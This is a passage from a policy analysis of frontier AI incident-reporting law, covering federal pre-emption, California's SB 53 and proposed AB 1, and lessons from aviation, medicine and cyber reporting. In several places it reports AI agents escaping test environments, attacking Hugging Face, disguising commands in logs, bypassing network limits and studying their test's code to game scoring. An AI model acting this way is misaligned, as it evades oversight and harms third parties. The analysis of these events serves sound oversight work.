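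The main argument against pre-emption is that the FRONTIER Act itself draws on state laws. Its framework comes from California, its 72-hour deadline was already in New York and Illinois law, and its annual audit comes from Illinois. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI legislation, and Congress has so far relied on their results. Permanent pre-emption would stop states from testing new rules. California found within a year that its definition of an incident might not cover the Hugging Face attack, and legislators there soon proposed a broader one. Congress would have to correct any mistake in the federal definition, and it has not yet passed a law on the subject.

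Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further. Developers would lose the certainty of a single rule, but everyone would get basic protection, and states could keep filling the gaps. A temporary ban on stricter state rules, as in the June draft, would at least make Congress review the results. The FRONTIER Act's permanent clause is the riskiest choice while so much of the federal system is untested, although its narrower scope makes it easier to defend than earlier attempts.

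Those attempts had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new pre-emption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

### The White House's two orders

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The order called for legislation to create one national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

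In early 2026 the White House said in a policy framework that Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", Zweifel-Keegan reports. Less than three months later, Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for some frontier developers to share models with the government before public release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

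Zweifel-Keegan calls this a pivot towards oversight, which is fair for testing. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the order does not replace the duties in the state laws. The administration has opposed state regulation while offering developers a federal system they can decline. The FRONTIER Act would give the administration the national rule it wants, but it would also create a new official with power to make rules and would limit the President's freedom to restrict models.

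### California's clause for an equivalent federal rule

SB 53 already contains a way to avoid duplicate incident reports without pre-emption. Cal OES may, by regulation, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it does not have to require any report to California.

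A developer that wants to use the alternative must declare this to Cal OES. It then complies with the state's incident rules to the extent that it follows the federal ones. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53, so the California Attorney General can still seek a penalty. Even a federal guidance document with no legal force of its own would become binding on a developer that chose it. The clause covers only incident reporting, so California would still require a framework and transparency reports from developers.

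Moran's bill is the best candidate for this treatment because its seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days and it covers many more events. Cal OES would first have to check that the Secretary's rules for urgent cases matched the state's 24-hour deadline and that the Secretary had designated the same models. California might then receive no reports from developers that chose the federal route, and Moran's limits on the use of reports would make it harder for the state to prove a breach. The June 2026 order would be a poor fit because it deals with pre-release testing, not incident reporting.

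The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would also be strict enough to qualify for designation under SB 53. That law lets California give up its own reports only after Cal OES judges that the federal rule is at least as good, and Cal OES can withdraw the designation if the rule gets weaker. But the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause would leave Cal OES little to decide, because Congress would make that judgement for every state before the federal reporting channel had opened.

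## California's AB 1 and the attempt to strengthen SB 53

On 7 December 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Congress was debating at the time whether to displace SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, and AB 1 would also place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers and let the state suspend a dangerous model. No committee has voted on the bill yet.

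### Why California reopened its law

SB 53 anticipated some revision by requiring the Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on which models and developers the law should cover. According to a California Legislature analysis, the advice must reflect new technology, the scientific literature and international standards. Bauer-Kahan acted before the department had given its first advice. That advice would not have addressed the biggest gaps anyway, because the doubts that arose in the summer of 2026 were about which incidents count and who checks a company's claims.

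In August 2026, weeks after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. OpenAI had an interest in doing so, since a company that expects new rules is better off helping to write them. But the request also made it harder for other developers to argue that the industry could not handle stricter rules than SB 53.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, mentions company leaders who had invited stricter regulation. It also refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes:

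- stationing outside evaluators in the labs of all large frontier developers;
- having outside organisations verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control.

Newsom would have had little reason to ask for a wider definition if he thought the existing one clearly covered those incidents.

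Lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing in October, Leathley reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who testified that month, has said SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe", according to Lost Coast Outpost.

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive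 self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The Governor's summary describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which is weaker than a ban because officials would still have to decide when to use it and how low to set the cap.

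Newsom had rejected some of these ideas in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, which included safety standards and a shutdown requirement. He still calls the veto "the right decision at the time", Lost Coast Outpost reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, agrees that the risks have become "so much more tangible" since then. But waiting for tangible evidence was risky, because a shutdown mechanism only helps if a company builds it before something goes wrong.

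### Which developers AB 1 would cover

AB 1 would change most of the provisions that drew criticism in 2026.

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
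| Risk assessment | Developer describes its approach and summarises results | Required before internal use and before release |
| Reportable loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | Includes incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its use of third parties | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
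| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES can issue them |

SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. AB 1 would cut the threshold to a tenth of that, as Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* (2026). Compared with a model that just reaches the current threshold, one about a third the size and trained on about a third as much text would still be covered. The lower threshold would also cover some models that more efficient training has kept below 10^26.

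California would adopt the EU's threshold after Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise it to 10^26. Both positions can make sense because the two laws use the threshold differently. The EU applies its systemic-risk duties to almost every model above its threshold, so a low number burdens many companies that are well behind the frontier, but AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for companies that pass a separate spending test.

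At the rate in the European Commission's H100 example, 10^25 operations would take about 5.7 million hours of processor time. If an hour cost $3, the training run would cost about $17 million. A company could therefore train a frontier model, still be far below $100 million a year, and so have only the lighter duties.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes large developers by their spending on frontier research and does not mention revenue. This would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 exempts from its framework requirement.

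The spending test has its own drawbacks. A company could define "frontier" research narrowly to stay below $100 million, whereas revenue already appears in its accounts. A profitable company could also drop out of the top tier. If a retailer with $50 billion in revenue trained one very capable model on a $60 million research budget, SB 53 would treat it as a large developer and AB 1 would not.

### Why one death could count as catastrophic

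There is a practical reason to lower the threshold from more than 50 casualties to one, even though doing so greatly stretches the word "catastrophic". A developer can test whether its model evades control, but it can hardly predict how many people would die if it did. A model that broke into a hospital's network might harm one patient or a hundred, depending on which machines it could reach. With a high threshold, a company can leave a real danger out of its framework by assuming that the death toll would be low.

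Developers could reasonably worry that they would have to plan for every fatal accident and neglect the disasters the law was written for. SB 53's conditions on what the model must have done would limit that problem if the Legislature keeps them. The lower death threshold would then cover a killing by a model that had escaped human control, but not the death of someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice.

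AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. Under SB 53, a company whose models were designing their successors would have to assess the danger only if it could foresee one of the harms the law lists. Ziosi and colleagues also think California will need a response to fully automated AI research, because it could cause an "intelligence explosion".

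### Assessing models before the company uses them

A company might never release a model that improved itself, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late. SB 53 only weakly covers internal use, because a company's staff could use a model for weeks before Cal OES received the next quarterly risk summary.

AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. They would also have to address any severe threats they found, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

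Assessing a model before using it is difficult, though, because developers learn what a model can do mainly by running it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. If such a test counts as internal use, the company has to assess the risk before it has the best evidence. If it doesn't, the rule would not have applied when the agents escaped.

One solution would be to require two checks. Before the first test, the company would have to show that its test environment could contain a model more capable than expected. It would then have to assess the model before giving it to staff for ordinary work. The November report's proposal for independent testing during training would fit this approach.

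### Incident reports within 24 hours

AB 1's wider definition of a critical safety incident matters more than its shorter deadlines, because a 24-hour deadline does not help if a company can decide it has nothing to report.

A day is often too short to find out what happened, so some first reports will be wrong. These errors are tolerable if the reports are short and the company has to correct them. SB 53 requires a brief report, which one person could write in an hour. An early report lets officials warn other possible victims, and the company can provide a better explanation later.

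However, the short deadline would make it more urgent to settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer notices an escape on a Friday evening and the head of safety hears about it on Monday morning, the delay uses up less than three of SB 53's 15 days, but under AB 1 the report could already be late. Unless the bill settles the question, companies will have a reason to keep managers uninformed.

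Over-reporting is a risk only if the new definition is very broad. Even if 15 developers each had 80 losses of control in a year, roughly the number OpenAI has admitted to, Cal OES would receive about three reports a day. A rule that covered every attempt by an agent to get around a safeguard could produce far more reports from a single company.

The Legislature could prevent this by limiting the duty to agents that gained access without permission, disabled their monitoring or escaped a test environment. Companies could also group repeated events of the same kind. Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

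### Evaluators inside the companies

AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside each large developer. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer make little use of outside evaluators, and in Illinois a developer will pick and pay its own auditor.

An embedded evaluator would have two advantages over an annual auditor. Because the state would assign the evaluator, the company could not replace one who reached an unwelcome conclusion. The evaluator could also raise a problem while there was still time to fix it, for example by asking why tests were continuing despite a warning. An annual auditor might discover the ignored warning only months later.

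California has only begun to increase the number of people available for this work. In September Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His executive order gave the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 to publish the requirements for the independent organisations and until December 2027 to lay the groundwork for the register. If the state assigned four evaluators to each of 15 developers, it would need 60 evaluators, while the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in August.

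Evaluators could also lose their independence after they start working at a company. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and some will hope the company hires them later, probably at a much higher salary. The state could move evaluators between companies every year or two and bar them from joining a company they had recently examined. Both rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, but without them, having the state assign evaluators would solve only part of the independence problem.

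Companies also have good reason to worry about secrecy. Evaluators could see unreleased models, security weaknesses and research plans that a competitor or foreign government would pay a great deal for. Rotating evaluators between companies increases the risk, because one person might know two competitors' secrets. Working on site is safer than sending sensitive files to an agency, since the files can stay on the company's systems. Evaluators also don't need a copy of the weights to run most tests. The law could require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential but guarantee their right to report a danger to the state without the company's permission.

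### Emergency orders and penalties

SB 53 provides only for fines, so Attorney General Rob Bonta had to rely on older laws to ask a court to halt OpenAI's risky testing. AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. The orders could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek.

The power to demand information may be the more useful one. If officials could get an agent's activity logs on the first day of an incident, instead of arguing over subpoenas as Bonta has with OpenAI, they could judge whether a shutdown was necessary or a smaller step would be enough.

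The harm from a mistaken order would depend on what it stopped. Pausing a training run for three days mainly delays the next model. Suspending a model that hospitals and software companies rely on would disrupt thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the incident. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and quick hearings would be sensible checks on any power to issue such orders. An order also has little effect on a model whose weights are already free to download.

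Cal OES would need technical expertise to use these powers well. Some of it could come from a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which Mowshowitz lists among the bill's provisions. The companies would also need to prepare. The November report recommended that they develop shutdown procedures and have someone verify that the procedures work, because an order is of little use if the developer cannot find every copy of a running agent.

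AB 1 also has a section on penalties, and Mowshowitz describes the bill partly as SB 53 with "actual enforcement". The current maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a minor expense for a leading developer. A suspension would cost a company that earned $20 billion a year from a model about $55 million for each day it could not sell the model, equal to 55 maximum fines.

Bauer-Kahan would also strengthen SB 53's whistleblower protections, which mainly cover safety staff.

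### Large companies, small rivals and Congress

Mowshowitz endorses AB 1 but expects its technical problems to be fixed. He argues that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier labs. He is anticipating the objection that OpenAI asked for stricter rules because large companies want a regulatory moat, meaning rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

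That answer works well for small companies that build products on other people's models, but less well for a growing developer that has just crossed the spending threshold. If hosting evaluators and preparing assessments cost $5 million a year, that would be 4% of a $125 million frontier research budget but 0.05% of a $10 billion one. The Legislature could reduce the difference by assigning fewer evaluators to smaller developers or paying for evaluators with fees based on research spending. It should not exempt smaller developers entirely, because a model's dangers do not depend on its developer's budget.

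Some AI researchers support the bill, but that doesn't mean their employers do. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs it based on what he has heard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he hoped Google would support it. If the bill mainly protected large AI companies from competition, those companies would have reason to lobby for its costliest parts, including the emergency orders and the evaluators.

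A federal law could still undo much of this work. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause is a similar threat. Neither has passed, and a new Congress begins on 3 January. Waiting for Congress would leave California with a definition of an incident that its own officials cannot agree on. If Congress does legislate, it could at least use California's experience with embedded evaluators to judge whether the idea works.

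### Prospects in the Legislature

Lawmakers introduced AB 1 and 20 other AI measures on the first day of the new session. SB 27, a more restrictive bill introduced the same day, would let Cal OES limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier AI research. Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both bills, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute had urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, Newsroom America reports. In early December he instead planned an executive order to start the administrative work that the new bills would require. He leaves office in January, so the decision on whether to sign AB 1 would probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on AI legislation. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California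 state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

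## What reporting systems in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity show

AB 1 would make California's AI developers report more incidents, and sooner. But a legal duty does not guarantee that incidents get reported or that anyone learns from the reports. American aviation has collected confidential reports since the 1970s, researchers in medicine have estimated how much harm goes unreported, and the US government has spent more than four years trying to introduce compulsory reporting of cyberattacks.

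### Aviation's confidential reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline told its own staff what had happened but had no way to tell other airlines. In December a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. NASA took over receiving the reports in April 1976. Because NASA does not license or fine pilots, they can report their mistakes to it without telling the FAA.

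NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System works. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can voluntarily report dangerous situations as well as things that have already gone wrong. In return, the FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for a violation if they meet four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
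- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found that the person broke aviation rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still find that someone who files a report broke the rules. A federal regulation bars it from using the report itself in enforcement, with some exceptions (NASA, 2016). Air traffic controllers can also report to NASA, but a separate programme protects them from penalties (NASA, 2017).

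Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. A coded version without names may go into a public database. After collecting more than 1.4 million reports, NASA stated that it had never exposed a reporter's identity.

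The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By then the total had passed two million, and NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 278 reports.

One 2023 alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so crews would not mistake a closed area for one in use. In another case, two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to correct the charts within months.

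These cases show how a report can lead to a repair even though NASA cannot order one. NASA chose them as examples of success, and they do not show how many accidents the scheme has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

The scheme has also had trouble keeping up with the number of reports it receives. Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that the scheme's funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%.

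### Unreported harm in medicine

Researchers cannot tell from NASA's two million reports how many incidents went unreported. In medicine, they can estimate the missing share by comparing staff reports with patients' records. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) cites a 2000 review which estimated that 50–96% of adverse events, meaning harm caused by medical care, went unreported. At those rates, a hospital that received 100 reports could have had 200 to 2,500 adverse events.

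A gap that large makes trends easy to misread. Suppose a hospital persuades its staff to report 8% of adverse events instead of 4%. Its reports double even though patients are no worse off, and an official who penalised it for the increase would discourage other hospitals from reporting. The estimate is evidence of underreporting, but it does not show which reforms would raise reporting.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Schwab and colleagues cite a public database that recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The 55% increase might reflect more harm, wider use of AI or closer attention from the press.

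An AI regulator could measure under-reporting more easily than a hospital can, because agents leave detailed logs. Auditors could check a random 1% of a company's agent runs for reportable events. If they found ten, the company probably had about 1,000 in total. If it had reported only 80, its reporting rate would be about 8%.

Auditors would need to read logs that agents cannot edit. Hochberg notes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI found no sign that this tampering had affected the logs its monitors use.

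### The delayed US rule on cyberattacks

Before Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, the government relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the change to major attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the East Coast.

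The act will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties do not start until CISA's final rule takes effect.

CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then missed a target of May 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

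The breadth of the draft helps explain the delay. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites a security executive's estimate that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. If each filed one report a year, CISA would receive about 870 a day, three times the daily rate of NASA's aviation scheme in 2023. Critics warned that the draft's definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

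A frontier AI law covers far fewer companies than the cyber rule, so its rules should be quicker to write. Still, the cyber rule's delay suggests that officials may need more than the 180 days some federal AI bills give them to settle important details. California avoided this delay by defining an incident in the statute, but officials cannot correct that definition without the Legislature.

Meanwhile, the government is trying to get more voluntary reports. A White House memo of 7 December gave agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. Agencies are to look for ways to reduce the legal risk of reporting, but companies must still fix the weaknesses they report, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026).

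A 2015 law offered some protection to companies that shared threat data, but accounts of its status conflict. Stan reports that the protections lapsed in January. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) describes the law as still in force but at risk of expiring. A company deciding whether to volunteer information needs to know which is true, because it has little reason to rely on protection that Congress may let lapse.

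### Near misses and actual harm

The United crew had a near miss in 1974, and a warning to other airlines might have saved the TWA flight. Near misses are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If one in 500 escapes by AI models from test environments led to serious harm, an agency that was told only about harm would miss, on average, 499 escapes before its first report.

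OpenAI had another such event on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. Hochberg reports that the company paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. An official could learn a good deal about how well the company's containment works from that event, whether or not it hurt anyone.

However, near misses are harder to define than deaths, and a company can more easily argue that one never happened. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) offers a partial solution. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research, it would have AI providers help define what counts as an incident before one occurs. A company that had already agreed to count any unauthorised internet access as an incident would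 have trouble later dismissing it as trivial.

Legislators also have to decide which reports to make compulsory. Voluntary reports can capture problems that legislators did not anticipate, but companies may volunteer only the incidents that make them look responsible. Mandatory reporting catches more of the embarrassing incidents if enforced, although companies may then report only what the legal definition of an incident strictly covers.

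*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the level of harm as separate design choices. A law could therefore require reports of a short list of serious control failures and accept voluntary reports of everything else. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, similarly proposes combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and a channel for the public.

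### Punishment and candour

A company that reports an incident may face lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. If it stays silent, it may avoid all of them. A company that cared only about money would report when:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × (cost if exposed + fine for not reporting)

Suppose an incident would cost the company $50 million whether it reported the incident or someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 20% and the fine is $1 million, silence has an expected cost of $10.2 million, so the company stays silent. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to change that decision. If audits and whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 80%, a fine of just over $12.5 million would be enough.

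Lawmakers can also reduce the cost of reporting. In the original example, the company would report if confidentiality and lenient treatment brought that cost below $10.2 million. The leniency must apply only to companies that come forward, because extending it to all companies would also reduce the cost of staying silent.

Many real companies will report even when this calculation favors staying silent, because they want to keep their reputations and have employees who care about safety. But the calculation shows why it is a bad design to penalize the incident itself heavily and hiding it only lightly.

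In Hochberg's mathematical model of AI training, a penalty for detected cheating can similarly lead an AI system to hide its cheating when it would lose less by hiding than from the penalty. Rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it cannot do a task can help, as long as someone checks a sample of those reports. The model describes AI systems, not companies, but Hochberg notes that developers decide how much to disclose, and that rigorous testing for hidden misbehaviour can delay launches and reduce revenue. A developer that tests less for these reasons will also find fewer problems to report.

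Immunity can also be too generous. If proper containment costs $20 million and a company can cause an incident, report it and lose only $5 million, it saves money by skipping the containment. Aviation's protection was once so broad that the head of the FAA called it blanket immunity. To address the worst cases, the current rules exclude deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and deny the waiver to anyone with a recent violation.

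Under the cyber act, by contrast, officials cannot use a submitted report as evidence in an enforcement action, but they can punish the underlying conduct if they prove it another way. The protection does not cover answers that CISA obtains by subpoena, according to an executive quoted by Poireault. That exception would be vital for frontier AI because the company usually holds nearly all the evidence, and without a subpoena officials could be unable to prove the conduct independently of the report.

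The recipient's other powers also matter. NASA cannot punish anyone, while CISA will be able to issue subpoenas and, if a company does not comply, refer it to the Justice Department. Illinois will send AI incident reports directly to its Attorney General, who can sue the company that filed them. This helps enforcement but gives company lawyers a reason to write as little as the law allows.

A separate investigator could ease this conflict. In *AI Incidents*, a CSET paper on what a mandatory report should contain, Dixon and Frase (2025) recommend an independent agency to investigate facts that are not apparent when a company first reports. Engineers might speak more freely to an agency that had no power to fine anyone. It would still need a right to see logs and unreleased models, because a company with something to hide would not volunteer them.

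### What to report and what to publish

Early AI incident reports can be very short, so an investigator may have little to start from. CSET's template would record the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. A standard format would let officials compare incidents at different companies and notice, for example, that several agents had escaped through the same kind of software.

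Hochberg would also have companies report how long they took to detect an incident and trace its source, what they changed in response, and whether an independent monitor confirmed that the change had worked. These details matter because a developer can retrain a model until its monitor stops raising alarms without knowing whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to hide it. Nobody can check a retrained model just by looking at it, the way an airport inspector can check whether someone has repainted an X.

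Confidential reporting systems can still inform the public. NASA withholds the identity of anyone who reports an aviation incident but publishes much of what happened, and people have searched its database more than 332,000 times since 2006. Under California's confidentiality rules for AI, by contrast, the state knows which company reported an incident, but the public may see little more than totals.

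Computer security offers a useful compromise. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details only after a fix is available. An AI agency could likewise publish an account of each incident once the developer had fixed the flaw behind it. Hochberg warns that some details should stay secret even then, because a model could use a description of its monitors to evade them. OpenAI's agents had already studied the paper and code for their test to work out how it scored them.

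### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA can protect a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only five large frontier developers, so an AI reporting scheme cannot rely on anonymity to make companies candid. It would instead have to limit how officials and courts can use the reports.

The small number of developers also has advantages. CISA could never question 316,000 organisations in depth, but an AI agency could assign several specialists to each developer and follow up every serious report. It could also notice if one company reported far fewer incidents than its competitors and ask why.

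Officials have few AI catastrophes to learn from, but many smaller failures. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. These incidents and OpenAI's losses of control are enough for officials to start looking for patterns, but far too few to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A more serious difference is how quickly the technology changes. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about one part stays useful for years. A developer may replace a model within months, before an annual report about its failures appears. An AI agency would need to send warnings within days, as NASA does with its most urgent alerts.

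Some lessons should remain useful after the model is replaced, though. Hochberg points out that the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack were ordinary: impossible test tasks, persistent agents and infrastructure that let them communicate. A warning about any of these could help a company testing a different model.

Pilots also have a reason to be careful that AI companies lack, because a pilot is on board when the plane crashes. The people harmed by an escaped agent may have no connection with its developer. Granting immunity to AI companies is therefore riskier than granting it to pilots, and the case for keeping penalties for negligence is stronger.

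An engineer who notices that an AI agent has reached the internet is a closer equivalent to the pilot. A version of NASA's scheme for AI staff could accept reports from any employee or contractor, including reports of dangers that break no law. The FAA can address a pilot's main fear by promising not to suspend their licence, but an engineer fears being fired, and a regulator's promise of leniency cannot prevent that. The scheme would have to protect engineers from their employers, who in a team of ten may recognise who wrote an anonymous report from the details alone.

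## The same events under each law

As of December 2026, the six main regimes compare as follows.

| Law | Coverage threshold | What is published | Only to government | Incident deadline | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million annual revenue | Framework, transparency report | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
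| EU AI Act with its Code (in force) | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Summary of training content; other summaries "if necessary" | Full framework, Model Report, incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Outside evaluators before release, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act (enacted, starts January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
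| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, starts January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus redacted audit report | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; framework and audit above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Framework, transparency report, redacted audit report | Unredacted copies, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | 72 hours | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the very largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
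| AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 operations; strongest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research | SB 53's documents, with stricter requirements | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | 24 hours | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Penalties, plus orders that can suspend a model |

Suppose a Californian developer earns $3 billion a year, spends $5 billion a year on AI, sells its models across the United States and Europe, and has signed the EU's Code. Assume that every duty in the table has taken effect and that both bills have passed, without the FRONTIER Act displacing the state laws. The company is then in the top tier of every regime, so any gap in what it must report comes from the definitions, not its size.

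### The developer releases a new model

The new model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". New York and Illinois have the same rule, and the FRONTIER Act would apply it nationally. So anyone can read a summary of the risk tests by release day.

The AI Office in Brussels receives more information, and sooner. The developer notifies it about the model within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations, and sends it the full Model Report by release or up to 15 business days after release. The European public has a right to a summary of the training content, but to a summary of the risk assessment only "if necessary".

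Six months later, the developer lets anyone download the model's weights. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the developer could argue that the model is unchanged, even though the filters on its own servers don't apply to downloaded copies. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would rule out that argument because it lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification.

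If the developer had kept the model for its own staff, none of the American laws would require a public report. Officials would get only the confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, unlike SB 53, the developer would need the Under Secretary's agreement to send these summaries less often than every three months.

### Thieves copy the weights

If an outsider copies the weights of the developer's best model and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft in California, New York or Illinois. California's SB 53 covers such a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the other two states use the same definition.

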